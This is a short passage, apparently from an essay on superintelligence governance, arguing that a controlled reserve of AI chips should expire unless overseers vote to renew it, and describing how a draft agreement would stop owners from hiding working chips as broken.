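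Finally, the reserve needs an end date. People who value a stock can easily find reasons to keep it a little longer, as they have with smallpox, so the reserve should close unless the overseers vote to renew it, perhaps every year. Closing it means destroying every copy of the key and accounting for every chip. The draft agreement on superintelligence would count a broken chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, which would prevent an owner from reporting working chips as broken and using them to start another reserve.
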